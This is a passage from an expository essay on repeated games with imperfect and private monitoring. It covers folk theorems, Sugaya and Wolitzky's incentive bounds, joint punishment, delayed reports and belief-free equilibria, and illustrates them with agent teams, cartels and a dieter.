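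When δ is 0.95, turns in about 4.4% of later rounds are enough to cover one transfer. When δ is 0.99, 0.8% is enough. If the agents normally divide the turns equally, their average payoffs are about 0.98 when δ is 0.95 and 0.996 when δ is 0.99. These figures are slightly too favourable because the agents also need some turns in reserve, since a run of bad signals against one agent would use up its turns. As the agents become more patient, the reserve shrinks, and so does the payoff lost to sustaining cooperation.

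The general proof uses a set of payoffs with a smoothly rounded edge, just inside the feasible limit. Near any point, a rounded edge is almost flat, so a small transfer along it goes only slightly outside the set. When 1 − δ halves, the transfer also halves, but the distance it goes outside the set falls to about a quarter. The players have room to absorb this overshoot because today's cooperation gives them slightly more than their long-run target, so later payoffs can average slightly less. That room only halves when 1 − δ halves, so for patient enough players it exceeds the overshoot, and the whole set passes the self-generation test.

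Without money, the players in this game cannot average exactly 1 each. Levin explains why players generally cannot cooperate perfectly when signals are noisy. To average exactly 1, both players must cooperate in every round, whatever signals they see, and then nothing deters defection.

Transfers also make it harder for the players to call off a punishment. The firms in a price war would all gain by ending it early, but a component receiving a transfer has a reason to insist that it continue. In some games, patient players can achieve fully efficient outcomes in which every later payoff is also efficient. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (2006) points out that these players would never all prefer to switch to another equilibrium.

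### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds the signals and the stage game fixed while δ approaches 1, as Wolitzky stresses, so it applies to weak and strong evidence alike. If each component's signal were correct only 51% of the time, the theorem would still apply, but the transfer needed at a δ of 0.99 would be forty times as large, about 0.5. Making even one such transfer would require the components to give up full cooperation in a third of later rounds. For components with a given degree of patience, the scope for cooperation depends on patience and signal precision together, which Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) analyse in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*.

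The theorem also shows only that cooperative equilibria exist, not which equilibrium to expect. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, and so is an arrangement that gives one part 1.4 per round and the other 0.1. Even if an agent's parts can identify cheats, one part could still exploit another indefinitely.

Finally, the parts must be able to gain at each other's expense. If their payoffs always rise and fall together, knowing who slacked is useless, because any punishment hurts both equally. This doesn't matter if they want exactly the same thing, since neither is then tempted to cheat. The condition is harder to meet for a person's successive selves, because a later self can hardly take anything from one that has already acted. Other ways of assigning credit don't need such transfers. Neural network training, for example, uses gradients to adjust each part according to its effect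 on the error, with no exchange between the parts.

### When the parts do not know what the signals mean

So far, the players have known exactly how likely each signal is after each combination of actions. A firm with years of sales records might be able to estimate these probabilities, but the parts of an agent often have less data. A newly assembled team of agents doesn't know how often a client rejects sound work, and a new dieter doesn't know how much of a high reading on the scale is due to salt.

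Fudenberg and Yamamoto study games in which chance selects one of several possible states of the world at the start, and no player observes which. The state determines how the signals depend on actions, and sometimes the payoffs too. The players may come to hold different beliefs about the state, because each knows its own past actions but not the others'. Fudenberg and Yamamoto therefore look for strategies that depend only on public signals and are in equilibrium whatever the state, so that no player needs to work out what the others believe.

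The players might not know which action is the cooperative one. In one example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in both of its possible states, but the action that counts as cooperation in one state counts as defection in the other. If each round's signal reveals the state and what each player did, the players can try one action, learn which state they are in, and cooperate from then on under the usual threat of punishment.

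With noisy signals, the players have to learn about the state while deterring each other from cheating. The most demanding version of the theorem therefore requires signals that reveal the state even if one player deviates. For two players with two actions each, this takes four signals instead of three. Three can still sustain payoffs better for everyone than one-shot play.

Two partnerships with three levels of output show how much the details matter. In the first, the two partners' efforts have different effects on the chances of high, medium and low output, but nobody knows which partner has which effect. The partners can find out by having one slack openly while the other works. Neither can hide the answer by deviating alone, and patient partners can get close to full efficiency.

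In the second partnership, the partners know how effective the first partner's effort is, but not whether the second partner's is fully effective or only a fraction β as effective. If β is 0.6, a weak partner who always works produces the same outcomes, on average, as a strong one who works 60% of the time. Fudenberg and Yamamoto call such states "entangled". Any punishment that deters a strong partner from slacking also falls on a weak partner who always works. For some payoffs, the partners then stay a fixed distance from efficiency, however patient they are. If they knew how effective the second partner was, the ordinary folk theorem would apply in either case.

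This negative result covers only strategies that work in every state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto accept that this restriction is less compelling when such strategies do badly and strategies that rely on the players' beliefs do well. Still, the confusion they describe could arise inside one agent. A dieter who never cheats but whose weight responds slowly to restraint may record the same readings as one who cheats two days in five but whose weight responds quickly. Later time-slices who have only the notebook can't tell which dieter they used to be, so a rule strict enough to stop the cheating would also punish the dieter who never cheated.

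## How precise must monitoring be, and does more information always help?

Under the folk theorem, components whose signals are right only 51% of the time can still cooperate if they are patient enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how patient they must be. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* implies that two components with such signals cannot cooperate at all in any equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma unless their discount factor δ is above about 0.992.

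### A limit on incentives

In any equilibrium, and for any deviation, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that

average gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The left-hand side is a player's immediate gain from deviating, averaged over the whole game with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gains 1 in each round where it would otherwise have cooperated, so its average gain is the share of rounds in which it was supposed to cooperate.

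The ratio δ/(1 − δ) is the combined weight of all later rounds relative to the current one. It is 9 when δ is 0.9 and 99 when δ is 0.99.

*Detectability* measures how much a deviation changes the signal probabilities. If a signal *y* has probability p(*y*) when the player follows the arrangement and p′(*y*) when it deviates, detectability is the chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ [p(*y*) − p′(*y*)]² / p(*y*).

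Dividing by p(*y*) gives more weight to changes in signals that are normally rare. If a component's signal is good 60% of the time after it cooperates and 40% after it defects, χ² is 0.2²/0.6 + 0.2²/0.4, or about 0.17. If those rates are 90% and 10%, χ² is about 7.1.

Payoff variance is how much a player's payoff varies from round to round and between possible runs of the game. A player who gets the same payoff whatever happens has zero variance, and nothing deters it from deviating.

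The proof has two steps. First, a deviation that gains a player *g* today is deterred only if it lowers the player's expected continuation value by at least (1 − δ)*g*/δ. Second, a deviation can lower this value only by making some signals more likely and others less likely, so when the probabilities barely change, the continuation values after different signals must be far apart. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance of the continuation values must be at least ((1 − δ)/δ)² × *g*²/χ².

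The other step limits how much continuation values can vary. A continuation value is an average of later payoffs, so it can vary only if those payoffs do. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up the variance round by round and find that, if payoffs have variance *V*, the variance available per round is on average at most (1 − δ)*V*/δ. The required variance cannot exceed the available variance, and rearranging this inequality gives the theorem.

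Averaging incentives over time makes the limit tighter. An arrangement could make a player's whole future depend on what it does on one day. This would motivate it strongly that day but leave little to motivate it on other days. Earlier bounds looked at each moment separately, so they allowed incentives to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit on average incentives grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ). When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, 1/(1 − δ) becomes a hundred times as large, but their limit becomes only about ten times as large.

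### Ceilings in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each component has its own signal, which is correct with probability π. Define

X = δ/(1 − δ) × (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)),

where the second fraction is the detectability of a defection. Let *w* be the components' average payoff per round. In this game, each act of cooperation adds exactly 1 to the total payoff, so *w* is also the average share of rounds in which a component cooperates. Applying the theorem to a component that always defects gives *w* ≤ X × payoff variance.

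For a given *w* of at least one half, the variance is greatest if the components never defect together, and either both cooperate or take turns at cooperating alone. The variance is then (1 − *w*)(4 + *w*), so

*w* ≤ X(1 − *w*)(4 + *w*).

When *w* is below one half, the greatest possible variance is *w*(5 − *w*). The condition becomes 1 ≤ X(5 − *w*), and no positive *w* satisfies it if X is 1/5 or less.

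| π | Detectability | Ceiling on *w* at δ = 0.9 | Ceiling on *w* at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.55 | 0.040 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.51 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0 |

At a δ of 0.9, cooperation is impossible if π is below about 0.54. More patience can make up for worse signals, but the patience needed rises quickly. Halving a signal's advantage over a coin toss, for example from 60% to 55%, cuts detectability to about a quarter, so the future has to weigh about four times as much. With 51% signals, even a δ of 0.999 gives a ceiling of 0.89.

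These figures are upper limits that the components may not be able to reach. When π and δ are both 0.9, for example, components that respond to bad signals by sometimes switching to permanent defection can get about 0.74. When π is 0.6, joint punishment cannot sustain any cooperation, because it needs a signal that is more than twice as likely after a defection as after cooperation, and even two bad signals at once are only 1.5 times as likely.

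### Why it doesn't matter who sees the signals

The ceilings are the same for public and private signals. To prove this, Sugaya and Wolitzky imagine a *blind game*, in which a neutral mediator sees every signal and privately tells each player what to do, while the players see nothing. The mediator can reproduce any equilibrium of the original game by working out what each player would have done and recommending it. The players also have fewer ways to cheat, because they know less. So if they cannot cooperate in the blind game, they cannot cooperate however the same signals are distributed.

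For a team of agents, the mediator might be a lead agent that reads every log and tells each of the others what to do next. It could help the team get closer to the ceiling, but could not raise the ceiling without better logs.

The limit is tighter if the mediator has to rely on what the players report. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that detectability must then be measured against the best false report a deviating player could make. If no one else can observe an agent's slacking, the agent can report whatever an honest agent would probably have seen. Detectability is then zero, which makes the limit zero too.

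### When patience and precision are enough

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. Players behave almost as they would in a single round if detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, but can sustain almost any payoffs that improve on single-round play if it is much larger. The second result holds however small detectability and 1 − δ are, so it is stronger than the ordinary folk theorem, where the signals stay fixed while δ rises.

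The converse is partial because it requires public signals, with a separate, independent signal for each player. It also excludes signals that are very rare relative to 1 − δ. A punishment that follows only a rare signal has to be harsh, as with the severe shortages of compute, and no player can lose more than the whole value of its future.

The gap between "much smaller" and "much larger" is also wide. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure it in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players act very frequently. A payoff within 0.1 of full cooperation requires a ratio of detectability to 1 − δ of at least about 1.8, but their proof that this payoff is attainable requires a ratio of about 339.

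The longer a deviation takes to detect, the more patient players must be to sustain cooperation. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players run a statistical test on what they have observed and start punishing when the test fails. A deviation either triggers punishment within some number of rounds, τ, or is too slight to gain much. The patience condition then applies to δ^τ instead of δ. In the prisoner's dilemma where players observe everything, cooperation requires δ to be at least 1/2. If a defector could collect 2 per round for ten rounds before anyone noticed, the condition would be δ¹⁰ ≥ 1/2, or a δ of at least 0.93. If detection took a hundred rounds, δ would have to be at least 0.993.

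### Many components and one signal

A shared signal becomes less useful as a group grows, because each member has less effect on it. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information in a signal by its *channel capacity*, the most that the signal can reduce uncertainty about the players' actions. A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most one bit. If the capacity per player is much smaller than 1 − δ, most players act nearly as they would in a single round.

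This depends on some noise in each player's own behaviour. Suppose an alarm sounds if anyone in a group defects. If nobody defects by accident, the alarm can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each player knows that its own defection would set the alarm off. But if each member of a group of a thousand defects by accident 1% of the time, the alarm sounds in almost every round, and a deliberate defection hardly changes the chance of it sounding.

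With a yes-or-no signal, the number of future rounds that players care about, roughly 1/(1 − δ), must grow at least in proportion to the size of the group to sustain cooperation. The same applies to other aggregate signals, such as a market price or a team's output, if they do not become more detailed as the group grows. If each player has its own signal, the total information grows with the group, and larger groups need little or no extra patience.

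Cooperation doesn't require monitoring everyone all the time. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider random audits, in which each player's action has the same small probability of being revealed in every round. For a given channel capacity, audits do almost as well as any other kind of monitoring, and the extra patience they may require grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. In an earlier version of their paper, they conclude that checking a few people's contributions to a public good is more practical than measuring the total. By the same reasoning, someone running thousands of agents would do better to read the logs of a few randomly chosen agents than to watch only the total bill.

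The audits work because they allow punishments that target individuals. If a group can only punish everyone together, the best scheme is to punish when the number of bad results passes some threshold. But in a large group, one player's action rarely decides whether the threshold is crossed. For a single action to matter enough relative to the risk of a false alarm, the threshold must be set where it is almost never crossed, and then only an enormous punishment deters anyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the patience needed for cooperation grows almost exponentially with the size of the group.

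Suppose an agent's task fails 10% of the time when the agent works and 90% of the time when it shirks, shirking gains the agent 1, and its best and worst payoffs differ by 3. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's argument, joint punishment of 1,000 such agents would work only if 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, were at least several thousand. For 4,000 agents, it would have to be in the trillions. A team of sixteen can easily meet the requirement, so this obstacle applies to large groups of agents and not to small teams.

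Large human groups tend to rely on individual checks. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers, none of whom has much reason to fear setting off a price war. The cartel monitors each member's sales and can search a rule-breaker's sugar shack and impound the syrup.

Some systems hide individual actions on purpose. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers signals that satisfy a version of differential privacy, a guarantee that one player's action hardly changes the probability of any signal. When that guarantee is strong enough relative to the players' patience, deviating has almost no effect on what the others do later. Players then have little reason to fear punishment, and repeated play becomes nearly the same as one-shot play.

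### More accurate signals

So far, better information has always helped. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved a general version of this for public signals. One signal is a *garbling* of another if adding random noise to the better signal produces the worse one. Players with the better signal can sustain every payoff that players with the worse one can, because they can add the noise themselves, using a random draw that they all see, and then play as they would with the worse signal. Often they can sustain more payoffs as well. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023) introduces a broader comparison, *weighted garbling*, and uses a prisoner's dilemma to show how better monitoring raises what players can achieve.

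Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked in this way, so the ranking does not rule out cases where a less sensitive signal helps. In *Less Is More* (2006), Kandori and Obara describe an "observability paradox" in a prisoner's dilemma. The best equilibria that treat both players alike approach full efficiency as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' actions.

The formula for joint punishment shows one way in which a less sensitive signal can be more useful. Compare two alarms:

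| | After cooperation | After one defection | Detectability | Likelihood ratio | Best symmetric payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm A** | 20% | 60% | 1.0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| **Alarm B** | 1% | 8% | 0.5 | 8 | 0.86 |

A defection changes the probability of alarm A by 40 percentage points and that of alarm B by only 7. Alarm B is still better for patient players who have to punish jointly, because it rarely sounds when both have cooperated, so they lose less to punishments triggered by false alarms. Less patient players may prefer alarm A, which works when δ is at least 0.83, whereas alarm B requires at least 0.94.

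This is consistent with Kandori's earlier theorem because alarm B is not a garbled version of alarm A. Adding noise to alarm A cannot produce a signal that is eight times as likely after a defection. Whether a signal is "more informative" can depend on what the players use it for.

### Sooner is not always better

Kandori's theorem compares signals that arrive at the end of each round. It does not cover cases where players receive the same information earlier and can use it to choose when to cheat.

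Pearce and colleagues also studied the timing of information in their 1991 paper, which gives the formula for the loss from joint punishment. They compared making players more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and reporting results to them sooner. With perfect monitoring, these three changes are equivalent. With noisy monitoring, greater patience always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less of it possible when players are already patient.

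The earlier example of two agents who share a compute budget shows why delay helps. The budget runs short on 10% of days if both cooperate and on 50% if one takes too much. With daily reports, joint punishment can get them at most 0.75 each. In the delayed version, they receive reports only every *T* days and punish only if there was a shortage on every one of those days.

If both agents cooperate, the probability of punishment is *p*^T, where *p* is 0.1. If an agent takes too much on one day, it rises to *qp*^(T−1), where *q* is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, each agent must therefore lose 1/((*q* − *p*)*p*^(T−1)) when punished. Multiplying this by the probability of a false alarm, *p*^T, gives an expected loss of *p*/(*q* − *p*), or 0.25, which is enough to deter cheating on all *T* days, however long the period is.

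| Days between reports | Cost of the punishment | Average loss per day | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.083 | 0.917 |

Cheating on several days is not worthwhile either, because each extra day of cheating makes punishment five times as likely. But the punishment becomes ten times as harsh with each extra day of delay, so a three-day delay works only if δ is at least about 0.996.

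The scheme also fails if the agents learn the results early. If there is no shortage on the first day, the punishment cannot happen, and an agent that knows this can take as much as it likes until the next report. A dieter whose rule depends on the week's average weight has the same problem if they weigh themselves daily, because a few low readings early in the week may let them eat cake at the weekend without breaking the rule.

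Frequent reports are especially harmful when the evidence of slacking is an absence of good news. Suppose two agents maintain a website, and users report an improvement three times a month on average if both agents work, but only once a month if one slacks. The probability of a day without such a report is 90% if both work and 97% if one slacks. These probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.07, so daily reports cannot support any joint punishment scheme. A whole month without a report, however, has a probability of 5% if both work and 37% if one slacks throughout.

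How much a monthly report helps depends on how often the agents can change their behaviour. If they must choose their effort for a month at a time, they can get 0.84. If they can slack for a single day, they can get only 0.52, because one lazy day raises the probability of an empty month only from 5.0% to 5.3%. When the evidence is the arrival of bad news, such as complaints, a single day's report can be strong evidence, so shorter periods do less damage.

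### How much does delay help when the parts can assign blame?

*Review strategies* collect signals over many rounds before anyone responds to them. They are appealing because a hundred noisy signals together are better evidence than one. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, asked how much players can gain this way if the signals also reveal which player deviated.

They compared players who see every signal at once with players in a blind game, where only the mediator sees the signals, and measured how quickly the lost payoff shrinks as δ approaches 1. When the players have a finite number of actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the loss with public signals shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ). Withholding the signals can make the loss shrink faster by at most a factor of √(−log(1 − δ)), which grows very slowly. If these rates held exactly, raising δ from 0.99 to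 0.9999 would divide the loss by 10 with immediate public signals and by about 14 with the best review strategy.

Pooling signals over a longer review period gives better evidence, but it also makes reviews less frequent, so the rewards and punishments after each one must be larger. When adjustments are small, players can mostly transfer payoff from one to another, wasting little. Large adjustments leave less room for such transfers and destroy more of the total payoff. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that this loss almost cancels the benefit of better evidence.

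A review must also be sensitive to slacking in a single round. Over *T* rounds, chance moves the number of good signals by about √*T*, so the probability that one signal decides the outcome is at most about 1/√*T*. This probability is even lower if the test is so lenient that honest players almost never fail. If the players lower the false-alarm rate too far, slacking in one round becomes safe.

This result and the one by Pearce and colleagues differ because their players punish in different ways. The agents with the shared shortage signal can only punish jointly, so a delay prevents a lot of waste by letting fewer false alarms deter more rounds of cheating. Players who can identify the culprit can use transfers, which leave much less waste for a delay to prevent.

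Delay can still matter a lot when blame is clear. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result concerns very patient players, and in earlier work they found large gains from secrecy in specific games with less patient players. Delay also helps if the players receive a single payoff at the end, because they then cannot transfer payoff between rounds. A team of agents that gets one grade for a finished project is in roughly this position.

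Delaying the results helps a team that has only an aggregate signal, but somebody has to collect them each day and keep them from the others until the review is over. If the collector is one of the components, it knows when the others are safe from punishment and when it is safe too.

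## What changes when each part sees only its own signals?

Suppose two agents each write half of a program. Each tests the other's code, and the test gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. Careful work counts as cooperation and careless work as defection, with the same payoffs as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Each agent keeps its verdicts to itself, so the monitoring is private.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's proven upper limit on cooperation is the same whether or not both agents can read all the verdicts, but private verdicts make that limit much harder to approach. Neither agent knows what the other has seen, so neither knows when a punishment phase should begin.

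### Why a component ignores a bad signal

Suppose both agents follow grim trigger, and one of them gets a bad verdict in the first round. Its partner had no reason to defect, so the verdict must be a mistake. The agent's own work was careful, so there is a 90% chance that the partner saw a good verdict and will cooperate again. Retaliating would only start a conflict. With δ at 0.9, the agent can expect about 0.35 per round if it treats the verdict as good, and about 0.20 if it starts defecting.

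It therefore does nothing. Its partner can predict this and be careless in the first round without being punished, so the threat that was supposed to sustain cooperation disappears. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, point out that this happens however accurate the signals are, because greater accuracy only makes an agent surer that its partner saw a good verdict.

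The firms in Green and Porter's cartel punish low prices even when they know that no firm cheated, because every firm sees the same price and expects the others to compete. An agent that privately sees a bad signal has no such expectation about its partner.

Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, consider two traders who meet twice, one sending lychees and the other mangoes. Good fruit sometimes spoils on the way, and only the recipient sees what arrives. The traders would like to send good fruit the first time, then reward each other by trading again or punish each other by refusing. This would work if both could see both deliveries, and the losses would vanish as spoilage became rarer. But when the traders see only the fruit they receive, no equilibrium without randomization has them sending good fruit the first time, unless spoilage in the two shipments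 is highly correlated.

Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general result of this kind in 1991. As Jehiel and Samuelson summarize it, if signals are independent, players don't randomize, and each player's choices depend only on its beliefs about what the others have seen, then the players play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, they always defect. Later research has looked for cooperation by relaxing one of these three conditions.

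### Shared mistakes and real doubts

One approach allows the errors in the traders' signals to be correlated. If the same bad weather spoils both shipments, a trader who receives rotten fruit has reason to think the other did too. In Bhaskar and van Damme's model, a good shipment spoils with probability ε and the two errors have correlation ρ, so a trader who receives bad fruit puts the probability that the other did too at ε + ρ(1 − ε). If ε is 0.1, this is 10% when the errors are independent and 82% when ρ is 0.8. At 82%, the trader expects the other to start punishing, and does best to punish too.

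Mailath and Morris (2006) studied almost-public signals, where players nearly always see the same thing. Players can then coordinate much as they would with a public signal, provided that their strategies depend on only a limited number of recent rounds. This limit stops small misunderstandings from lasting. With unlimited memory, one misreading might put two agents out of step permanently, but if they respond only to the last five verdicts, it can do so for five rounds at most.

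Another approach is to make a bad signal believable by having agents actually defect some of the time, a paradox Bhaskar and van Damme summarize as "cooperation requires defection". Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of being a permanent defector from the start. A bad signal about an agent in the first round then raises its partner's estimate of that chance from 20% to 69%, and the partner does better by retaliating than by continuing to cooperate.

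The loss can be large. In the two-round game, the equilibrium with random defection stays a fixed distance from full cooperation even as spoilage becomes extremely rare. This gap disappears if both traders also see a random event unrelated to the fruit, which economists call a *sunspot*. The event lets them sometimes agree to ignore what happened.

In longer games, each player also has to keep track of what the other probably believes. After a long run of good verdicts, the original suspicion has mostly gone, and with δ at 0.9 an agent does slightly better by overlooking the next bad verdict. Whether to retaliate therefore depends on the whole history. Researchers have found *belief-based* equilibria like this that come close to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only when signals are almost perfect.

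### A machine that keeps its partner indifferent

A player doesn't need to work out what its partner believes if all its choices are equally good whatever the partner has seen. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) uses this idea to prove that patient players with accurate enough private signals can reach any feasible payoffs above those of mutual defection. The strategies need only a few memory states and some random choices.

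A machine of this kind for the two agents has two states, and each agent runs its own copy:

- In the cooperating state, it cooperates. After a bad verdict, it switches to the defecting state with probability *s*. Otherwise it stays.
- In the defecting state, it defects. After a good verdict, it switches back with probability *s*. Otherwise it stays.

Call the agents A and B. Let *v*₁ be B's average payoff when A starts the round in the cooperating state and *v*₀ its payoff when A starts in the defecting state. Let Δ be the difference, *v*₁ − *v*₀. When A is in the cooperating state, B's options are:

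- cooperate: *v*₁ = (1 − δ) × 1 + δ(*v*₁ − 0.1*s*Δ)
- defect: *v*₁ = (1 − δ) × 2 + δ(*v*₁ − 0.9*s*Δ)

Both lines equal *v*₁ because B has to be indifferent. If B cooperates, A sees a bad verdict 10% of the time and switches with probability *s*, which costs B the difference Δ. If B defects, the bad verdict comes 90% of the time. Setting the two lines equal gives

0.8δ*s*Δ = 1 − δ, or δ*s*Δ = 1.25(1 − δ).

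Putting this into the first line gives *v*₁ = 1 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.875.

When A is in the defecting state, B's options are:

- cooperate: *v*₀ = (1 − δ) × (−1) + δ(*v*₀ + 0.9*s*Δ)
- defect: *v*₀ = (1 − δ) × 0 + δ(*v*₀ + 0.1*s*Δ)

The condition for indifference is the same as before, and the second line gives *v*₀ = 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125. The difference Δ is therefore 0.75, and the switching probability is

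*s* = (1 − δ)/(0.8 × 0.75 × δ) = (1 − δ)/(0.6δ).

Since *s* cannot exceed 1, δ must be at least 0.625. At 0.625, each agent copies its latest verdict, which is *tit-for-tat*. More patient agents are more forgiving. An agent responds to 19% of bad verdicts when δ is 0.9 and to 1.7% when δ is 0.99.

Each agent's machine controls the other agent's payoff. An agent that gets a bad verdict can therefore retaliate without loss, even if it is sure the verdict was wrong. The two agents also don't need to agree about what has happened, so they don't need a shared starting point for punishment.

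The payoff of 0.875 is the same as the likelihood-ratio formula gives for joint punishment when a bad signal is nine times as likely after a defection. But this payoff covers all rounds and gives early ones more weight, and cooperation declines over time. With δ at 0.9, two agents that start in the cooperating state stay there for about 27 rounds on average before a false alarm sends one of them into the defecting state. In the long run, both cooperate in 44% of rounds, both defect in another 44%, and only one cooperates in the rest. Each agent therefore ends up defecting half the time, even though both follow the arrangement throughout.

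By the same algebra, if verdicts are wrong with probability *e*, the payoffs are 1 − *e*/(1 − 2*e*) and *e*/(1 − 2*e*), and the switching probability is (1 − δ)/((1 − 4*e*)δ).

| Verdicts correct | Payoff when partner starts by cooperating | Payoff when partner starts by defecting | Switching probability at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.010 | 12% | 0.51 |
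| 90% | 0.875 | 0.125 | 19% | 0.625 |
| 80% | 0.667 | 0.333 | 56% | 0.83 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | none |

At 75%, the partner's state no longer affects an agent's payoff, so switching states can neither reward nor punish. An agent also has to retaliate more often when its evidence is worse, because each retaliation threatens a smaller loss. People seem to do the opposite. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, by Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, reports experiments in which many subjects used a forgiving version of tit-for-tat but tended to retaliate more when signals were accurate.

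### From the prisoner's dilemma to a general theorem

*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) named this class of strategies. An equilibrium is *belief-free* if, after every history, each player's plan would still be optimal if that player secretly learned everything the other had seen. If the players share a public random draw, two-state machines can produce every payoff the class can achieve.

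Ely and colleagues also found that the prisoner's dilemma appears to be exceptional. In most games, belief-free equilibria support many payoffs but fall short of a folk theorem, even as the noise disappears. Given a sequence that fixes which actions are acceptable in each round, one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another always form an equilibrium too. The players therefore don't need to coordinate, but they also can't reach payoffs that require coordination.

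A later extension, *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2004), removed the need for accurate signals in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as the signals are independent. It groups rounds into reviews. In an example from *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012), a good signal appears 60% of the time after cooperation and 30% of the time after defection. One day's signal is weak evidence, but a year of cooperation produces about 219 good signals and a year of defection about 110, and chance rarely moves either total by more than 25.

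As with delayed reports, a component that learned how its own review was going could tell when it was safe to slack. It can't learn this from its own signals if they are independent of the other component's, but it gets some clues if they are correlated. Private signals have an advantage over a public signal that someone has to keep secret, because each component collects evidence only about the other.

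Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski extended the approach to other games in 2006, provided the signals are almost perfect. As Sugaya describes their method, they divided the game into blocks of several rounds. At the start of each block, players are indifferent in the belief-free way, so they need not know what happened in earlier blocks. Within a block, players coordinate, and each has to form beliefs about what the other has seen.

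Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games without communication or a public random draw, if each player has enough possible signals. The proof combines blocks with reviews by turning each step within a block into a long review. At the end of each review, the players announce what they will do next. A player is punished if its announcement doesn't suit its partner's history, but the partner also adjusts its own behaviour so that keeping to the announcement is optimal. The players can then replace the announcements with actions that carry the same message.

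Sugaya's 2012 theorem does not require identifiability, only that somebody's signals distinguish each player's actions from one another. Sugaya attributes the inefficiency in the partnership that Radner and colleagues studied to the assumption that players respond only to public signals. Very patient players can do better if they also respond to private information, including their own past actions.

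### Would components really play this way?

An agent running the two-state machine does equally well by cooperating or defecting, whatever it sees. The arrangement depends on the agent still choosing the action that gives its partner the right incentive. Several results show that this is fragile.

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, imagines a large population in which pairs meet to play the repeated game and more successful strategies spread. Suppose that everyone uses the two-state machine and a few permanent defectors arrive. With verdicts that are 90% accurate, the payoffs are:

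| | Against the machine | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | 0.875 | −0.44 |
| **Permanent defector** | 0.875 | 0 |

Defectors do as well against the machine as the machine does against itself, because the machine makes its partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. They do better against other defectors than the machine does, because the machine sometimes cooperates with a defector. So the defectors take over, and a population of permanent defectors is stable. Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless it repeats a one-shot equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other belief-free equilibria fail even a much weaker test of stability. Heller sketches an extension to versions with reviews, and also shows that some well-known belief-based equilibria are unstable.

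Small private changes in payoffs can also undermine cooperation. The machine requires B to be exactly indifferent, but suppose that B's payoffs vary slightly from round to round in ways that only B knows. When careful work is a little easier than usual, B strictly prefers to cooperate and does so whatever its last verdict was. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, generalizes this to the principle that players do not act on private information that has no bearing on their own preferences. If players' preferences vary in this way, every belief-free equilibrium reduces to one-shot play, as does the first round of each block in Hörner and Olszewski's kind of equilibrium.

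Barton's result leaves some room for cooperation. Players may be able to approximate the same behaviour with strategies that do depend on their beliefs about each other. Cooperation may also survive if a bad signal changes what a player wants. An agent that would otherwise be indifferent about retaliating has a reason to do so if it slightly dislikes helping a partner after a bad signal, as long as this dislike outweighs the random variation in its payoffs.

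The machine also has to be tuned to the discount factor. The switching probability of 19% is set for a partner with a δ of 0.9. If the partner's δ is 0.95, the threat is stronger than needed, so the partner always cooperates and ignores its own verdicts. If its δ is 0.85, it always defects. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* considers strategies that must work for every sufficiently high δ. With independent private signals, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection, whereas with perfect monitoring the same requirement has little effect.

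*An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games* (Pęski, 2012) considers agents with limited memory. Suppose each agent sees a finely graded score instead of a pass or a fail. An agent with only a few internal states has to group the scores using cutoffs, perhaps retaliating below 60 and forgiving from 60 upwards. But scores just above and just below a cutoff give almost the same evidence about the partner, so the agent's expected payoffs barely change there. If its payoffs also vary a little at random, its behaviour can't change abruptly at the cutoff. Since its behaviour is also constant between cutoffs, it must ignore the score altogether.

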